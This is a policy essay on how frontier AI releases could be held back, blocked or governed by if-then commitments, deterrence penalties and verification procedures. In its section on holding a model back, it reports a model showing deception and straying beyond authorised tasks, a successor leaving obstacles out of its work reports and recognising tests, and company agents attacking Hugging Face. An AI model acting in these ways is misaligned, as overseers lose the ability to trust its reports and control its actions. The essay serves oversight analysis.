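AI developers would have much the same incentives. A developer with no access to the market loses 5 a week in the waiting example and wants the check to end. With a limited release it loses only 2 a week, and with full conditional approval it loses nothing and may prefer that the check never finishes. A regulator can correct this by making the approval expire on a fixed date unless the check is complete. The developer then has to ask for an extension, and the regulator doesn't have to fight to withdraw the approval. Congress went partway towards this in December 2022, when it let the FDA require a confirmatory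 trial to be under way before approval and simplified the procedure for withdrawing approval.

Even with an expiry date, conditional approval is suitable only for hosted models, because a regulator can't withdraw published weights.

### Holding a model back

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI did sell a lighter model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

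This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of its own test results, even in a close race. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But Infobae notes that the new model more often left out obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. An outsider can't tell from this how much of the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra OpenAI removed and how much the newer model learned to hide. To find out, an embedded evaluator could give both models the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, along with new tests that neither had encountered.

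A company can still use a model internally while withholding it from release, but OpenAI has sometimes held back internal work too. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some frontier training for two weeks. It delayed certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. Before letting GPT-6.2 Astra do more internal coding, OpenAI set up Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

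A developer usually decides alone when such a pause ends. It knows the most about the fault but also loses the most money by waiting, so at least one person outside the product team should have to agree before work resumes.

### A government power to block

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the US government should be able to stop AI model releases, including Anthropic's own. In an accompanying essay, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which need technical testing before they fly and which a regulator can ground. The case of Boeing's 737 MAX supports the comparison up to a point. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The grounding worked because airlines knew where every aircraft was. It came too late to prevent the crashes partly because the agency had left much of the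 original safety assessment to Boeing's own staff.

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, as a menu of options for lawmakers. Under the main one, an agency would review the developer's published documents and the report of an independent evaluator. It could act on any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluation.
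2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the model as deployed, even with its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek to restrict a model already in use. One suggestion for preventing abuse is to require the agency to sue for these remedies. If a catastrophe was imminent, a temporary order could take effect immediately, but it would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

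The third violation would matter most in practice. Evaluators have had as little as a week with a new model, and the worst consequence the developer now faces for this is a sentence in the evaluator's report. Under Anthropic's proposal, a rushed evaluation would itself be a reason to stop the developer's next release.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The financial thresholds weaken the first charge because they exempt smaller developers. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a basic audit at up to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. But a long delay could hurt a challenger far more than the fee, so the charge has some basis. The marketing charge, even if true, has no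 bearing on whether a government power to block dangerous AI would work.

Amodei raised a more serious objection in the essay, which is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and rules written too early may miss the real danger. Amodei thought this was a good reason to ask only for transparency in 2023 and 2024, but not in 2026, when the models' hacking abilities were plain. The case for going beyond transparency is strongest for cybersecurity. Anthropic also wants the power to block models to cover loss of control and automated research, where the tests are much less mature and an agency would be more likely to block the wrong model.

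A government could also use the power for political ends. For example, within ten days of the executive order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It added that if the government blocked every company's models over one narrow way around their safeguards, nearly all new releases would stop.

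An agency bound by the framework could not have issued that order on the evidence that Anthropic describes. No evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, and another clause would have required equal treatment of models with equal abilities. But the framework would also have stopped the agency if the government had been right and had known something that the evaluators didn't. Anthropic suggests, as one safeguard, that the agency should not act on its own assessment of risk. An agency that ran a test like Zero Energy itself could then not act on the result unless an evaluator reached the same conclusion. Letting the agency seek a short temporary order on its own evidence, and requiring it to show that evidence to a judge in private, would reduce this problem without letting officials act unchecked.

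Bove reports that when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. These arrangements might prevent a similar dispute, but they are voluntary and bind only the companies that join.

Another gap in the proposal is that developers would not have to publish a system card until they release a model, so the agency might begin its review after the public already had access. The agency could still ask a court to restrict access to a hosted model, but that would be too late for published weights. Lawmakers who adopt the framework would therefore need to add a separate rule barring developers from publishing weights until the evaluator has reported and the agency has had time to go to court.

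## Agreeing in advance what each result will trigger

A regulator that can block a model still has to decide which results are bad enough to justify blocking it. If it decides after seeing the result, whoever dislikes the result has a reason to dispute the test. METR's estimates of the length of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating, which leaves a lot of room for dispute. If a rule had required stricter security for any model above 40 hours without specifying how to count cheating, the developer would have defended the lowest figure and the regulator a higher one, and both would have had a reasonable case.

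Before the test, neither side knows for certain which method will favour it, so they can argue about which one best measures the danger. The developer can usually guess better because it can run similar tests privately, so the two sides should agree on a method early, ideally before training ends.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky (2024) calls a promise of this kind an if-then commitment. The developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment if necessary. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents the idea as a way to prepare for dangers that models do not yet pose, without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

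A usable commitment has five parts: a trigger, a way to measure it, an action, a deadline and someone who decides. For the invented developer whose model may break into at most two of 40 test networks, it could read:

> If the model with hash H, with its safety filters off, breaks into more than 2 of the auditor's 40 test networks in ten attempts at each, the developer will suspend paid access for everyone except the defenders on the attached list and stop using the model to build or improve other models. The auditor will run the test once, on networks the developer has never seen, and report by 1 February 2027. An attempt succeeds if the model reads the marked file on the network's main server, by any method. If the model refuses, the auditor will repeat the attempt with a version trained not to refuse. The suspension begins within 24 hours of the auditor's written notice. The auditor alone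 decides whether the model has crossed the limit. The developer may appeal to the regulator within seven days, but the suspension continues during the appeal. Only the regulator may lift it, after a changed model passes the test on 40 new networks. If the developer's delays prevent the auditor from reporting on time, the suspension begins on 2 February. If the auditor causes the delay, the deadline moves once, by two weeks.

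The word "once" in the second paragraph matters because reruns make it easier to pass by luck. A model that can break into 10% of such networks, twice the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing by luck. If the developer can demand two reruns after a failure, the chance of at least one pass rises to 53%. The last paragraph keeps the developer from gaining time by answering slowly.

Real commitments are seldom this specific. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes them as often vague and thinly justified, and compares them to an early version of a product that a company releases so it can improve it. He argues that critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions. That is reasonable for a company that is still learning, but a vague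 promise can't settle a dispute, and others have less reason to rely on a promise that the company can easily revise.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done so and that companies should therefore pause now. A developer could reply that nobody made the promise and that its author chose the trigger in hindsight. Even if a developer had made the promise, its wording would have led to an argument about what "looks like" deception.

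### When cheating does not pay

A commitment also needs a penalty large enough to make breaking it unattractive. Cankaya takes the rule from Aumann and Lindell's work on covert adversaries. Cheating does not pay when

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 500, the probability of detection must exceed 20% for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. That is much easier to achieve than near-certainty. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, each random inspection had a 3.0% chance of finding evidence of a hidden run. Eight inspections a year would give a 22% chance of detection, while a 90% chance would take about 75 inspections.

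But the cheat also considers whether detection will lead to punishment. If detection is 30% likely and punishment is certain to follow, the expected penalty is 150 and cheating isn't worthwhile. If the cheat thinks there is only a 50% chance of punishment after detection, the expected penalty falls to 75, too little to deter cheating. Agreeing on the response in advance raises the cheat's estimate of the chance of punishment, and may cost much less than doubling the number of inspections.

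The rule fails if a state that cheats successfully becomes too powerful to punish. A state that expected a secret AI programme to give it a decisive military advantage might not care what its rivals had promised to do afterwards. A penalty is useful against such a state only if the programme is detected before it succeeds.

### What a false report costs today

The table compares the penalties a hypothetical developer could face under three laws. The developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and expects to gain $100 million by hiding a bad test result and releasing its model on schedule.

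| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty for a false report | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency |
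| Who seeks or imposes the penalty | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Excuse for a false statement | Neither intent nor negligence | Good faith, if the statement was reasonable | Same as California |
| Maximum for one false report by this developer | $600 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Detection needed to deter it | More than 17% | Impossible | Impossible |

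The EU figures come from the European Commission's *Article 101*, which also allows fines for refusing access to a model. The Commission has to hear the developer first and consider how serious the offence is, so the fine could be far below the maximum. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase it.

In California, a developer certain to be caught would still come out $99 million ahead. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* gives the penalty as a maximum per violation, so the attorney general would have to prove more than 100 violations to cancel the gain. In New York it would take 35. New York also has a daily penalty, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* puts at $1,000 for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement, but that adds up to only $365,000 over a year. A developer that is caught may also lose customers or be sued by injured people,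 but those losses are harder to predict.

Both states considered much larger penalties. A California Legislature analysis records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York had originally set $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither state's original penalties would have deterred this developer. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For the 90-day training run that cost about $86 million in chip time, the maximum penalties would have been about $8.6 million and $26 million. A penalty tied to revenue, as in the EU, comes closer to matching what a large developer can gain.

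The reporting deadlines have a different weakness. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes California's 15 days as running from discovery. New York's deadline is harder to delay because, under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. But stolen weights count as a critical incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so until then a developer could have lost its weights permanently and owe no report under that heading.

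### Deposits

To penalize a developer with a fine, the regulator has to prove its case and then collect the money. A start-up can't pay a fine of ten times its worth, so the threat of one deters it no more than a fine equal to its worth would. A deposit solves this problem because the developer pays it to a third party before the check begins and gets it back after passing.

Deposits are expensive for honest developers too. At an interest rate of 8% a year, tying up 500 for three months costs 10. If a single failed check forfeited the whole sum and 5% of honest developers failed by mistake, each would lose another 25 on average. A sensible agreement would divide the deposit. The developer would automatically lose a small part for each week its records were late, because lateness is hard to dispute, and would lose the rest only if an investigation found cheating.

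A company that can't raise the money could buy a guarantee from an insurer, which would have its own reason to check the company's records. For an unfamiliar risk, though, the insurer might charge so much that only large companies could afford to take part.

### Cheating, fault or testing error

When a verifier reruns a sampled record and gets a different answer, the prover may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit during the original calculation, or the verifier's software may be wrong. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and points out that cheating becomes safer if the prover can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, while false accusations will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every bug as a violation.

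Cankaya wants the parties to test the system first to learn its usual false alarms, and to agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of error or malice. Cankaya doesn't specify the steps in the draft and asks for suggestions. The steps below are one possibility, and their time limits are invented.

| Step | What happens | Who sees the records | Time limit | The dispute ends if |
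|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat test | The clusters in the sealed room rerun the record, along with ten that both sides know to be sound | Nobody outside the room | 1 day | The mismatch disappears, or the sound records fail too |
| Wider sample | The prover opens 1,000 more records from the same machines | Nobody outside the room | 3 days | Mismatches are no more common than the parties agreed to tolerate |
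| Wider disclosure | The prover produces job schedules and repair logs, and its staff answer questions | Approved inspectors, on the prover's premises | 7 days | The inspectors trace the cause to a fault |
| Inspection | Inspectors take the machines apart, and a panel of three decides | Inspectors and the panel | 10 days | The panel finds a fault, finds cheating or cannot explain the mismatch |

The first step includes valid records to catch testing errors. If the clusters reject those too, the verifier has to repair its software before accusing anyone.

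A bit flipped during the original calculation is different, because no rerun will reproduce the wrong answer. The parties therefore need to agree on how many unexplained mismatches they will tolerate. Suppose trials show that honest equipment produces them in 0.1% of records. A verifier that checks 3,000 records a month should then expect three. If the agreement tolerates up to eight a month, and faults occur independently, an honest prover will exceed that limit in about 0.4% of months, or once in 22 years. A prover that falsifies another 0.5% of its records will exceed it in 99% of months. One that falsifies only 0.1% has a 15% chance of exceeding it in any month and an 86% chance over a year, well above the 20% needed in the deterrence example.

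A cheater with only a few valuable secrets could still hide them within the allowance. The wider sample should therefore also begin if the mismatches cluster on particular machines or in one customer's work, since random faults would rarely cluster this way.

These steps take 21 days in all. That is too long to leave the suspect machines running, since a cheat with 100,000 chips could retrain an existing model in seven hours. From the second step on, the prover should stop those machines or restrict them to work that the verifier can check in full. It should also preserve their memory and disks, because deleting a file takes seconds.

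The agreement also has to say what happens in case the panel can't explain the mismatch. One solution is to separate safety from punishment. The prover would keep its deposit, because nobody had proved that it cheated, but it would lose permission to use the machines until it could show what they were doing. This would sometimes be unfair to an honest prover, but it is the better rule when a wrong decision to stop could be reversed and a wrong decision to continue could not.

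### What happened with Iraq and Iran

In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and threatened "serious consequences" if it failed. The resolution set dates for Iraq's declaration and the return of inspectors. It did not specify how serious a failure would justify war or whether the Council had to vote again first.

The evidence was ambiguous as well. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely for rockets. Iraq also couldn't account for chemical and biological weapons that it said it had destroyed. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, warned that missing weapons did not necessarily exist, and said in March 2003 that the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two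 weeks later. Investigators eventually found that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991 but kept poor records of it.

Cankaya uses the case to warn against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The case also shows why an agreement should specify in advance how to treat missing records. A clear procedure would have made it harder to present a gap in the accounts as proof of a weapon. It might not have prevented the war, since a government with other reasons to invade could have ignored it.

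The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was much more specific. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, the two sides had 14 days to settle the matter, a joint commission had seven more to advise, and Iran had three to comply. Under an automatic "snapback" provision, any participant could notify the Security Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

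Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. Votes that would have continued or extended the relief failed, and the sanctions returned a month later. The mechanism worked as its designers had intended, but it left three problems unsolved:

- Somebody still had to start it. Iran had been exceeding the agreed enrichment limits since 2019, and the three governments acted only seven weeks before their right to do so expired.
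- Russia and China, along with Iran, called the return of the sanctions invalid. Making a penalty automatic in law does not force anyone to apply it.
- In October, Iran's foreign minister declared that a deal made the previous month to resume inspections was no longer relevant. The penalty therefore left the inspectors with less access just when they needed more.

An AI agreement could adopt the voting rule and avoid some of these problems. For example, a licence to buy advanced chips could lapse every six months unless the verifier confirmed that the buyer had complied, so nobody would have to start the process. The buyer's duty to admit inspectors should be in a separate agreement that continues if the licence lapses, though a state can break that agreement too.

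### How commitments come undone

A developer can withdraw a voluntary commitment. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that version as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that commitment.

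Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason for the change: if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible". The company also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

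Anthropic's post also described a measurement problem that any if-then commitment could face. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. This ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. In the terms of the draft above, the policy had a trigger but no way to measure conclusively whether a model had reached it.

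*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports another argument for the change. Because crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. This is a good argument for having somebody else decide whether a threshold has been crossed, but a weaker one for dropping the consequences of crossing it.

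The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing ASL-3 protections and adds regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals, which are not binding. Stronger protection against theft by states is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations:

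- It has clear evidence that it is well ahead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

These are if-then commitments too, but Anthropic decides whether the conditions apply, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know. Independent checks of its rivals' models and safeguards would supply some of that information, which could strengthen the commitments without changing their wording.

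In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any developer's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was also negative, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will weaken their own policies. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on safety. But they already doubted that it would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

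In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). The six-week delay to its next model shows that it meant this. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That is a real sacrifice in a close race, but Anthropic chose both the delay and the test for ending it, so a rival deciding whether to slow down too would have no firm commitment to rely on.

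Even the old promise had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version set a weaker condition, letting Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

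These clauses are understandable, since a safeguard at one company achieves less if the public can get the same dangerous help from another. But when several companies have them, one company's lapse can lead the rest to relax their safeguards too. Suppose five developers have such clauses, and each has a 10% chance in a given year of relaxing its safeguards without a rival having done so. The chance that at least one does is 41%, and the others may then follow. A mistaken belief that a rival had lapsed could have the same effect. A safer clause would require an independent evaluator to confirm the rival's lapse, and would let the developer relax only the safeguard that the lapse had made pointless.

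State law does little to stop a developer from changing its promises. California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but New York lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its RSP, so the promises that get the most public attention may not be the ones a state can enforce.

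### Five principles for a law

A law that bound every US developer would remove much of the reason for escape clauses. Amodei set out five principles for such a law in the November 2026 essay in which he proposed the 60- to 90-day wait. The requirements below follow the summary in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary in which Hot Air accuses Anthropic of wanting its own associates to audit its competitors.

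| Principle | What the law would require | What lawmakers still have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report before training or internal use of a new frontier model, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Who decides whether a report is good enough |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or organisations they license, with power to block training, internal use or release | "Unacceptable risk" |
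| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier company, from the government or licensed private bodies | What follows from a bad finding |
| Speed limit | A wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model can help improve later ones | "Significantly more capable" |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires, and blocks models that lack them | The thresholds and the safeguards |

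The last principle is an if-then commitment in which the government decides. It would apply even if a model posed no imminent danger, and a company couldn't withdraw from it when competition increased. The speed limit is the least open to dispute because the wait would apply to every sufficiently advanced model, without anyone first having to prove that a particular one was dangerous.

thezvi supports the principles on assessment, testing and embedded evaluators but asks what would give them teeth, since a reluctant company could write a risk report that met the letter of the law and revealed little. Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and compliance with it would not protect a company from lawsuits. Both provisions would add to the cost of cheating, which is useful while the existing state fines are so small.

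Critics disagree about whether the plan is too weak or too dangerous. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a particular model will be, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker.

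The objection from Westover and Sheffield is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic gave much the same account of its own thresholds in February. A law would change who decides and what happens next, but it wouldn't improve the tests. Lawmakers could partly avoid the problem by using triggers that are easier to measure, such as training compute or a general capability score, and by requiring the developer to show that a model above the limit is safe, though this would delay some harmless models.

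Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. Common Dreams reports that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports that bill.
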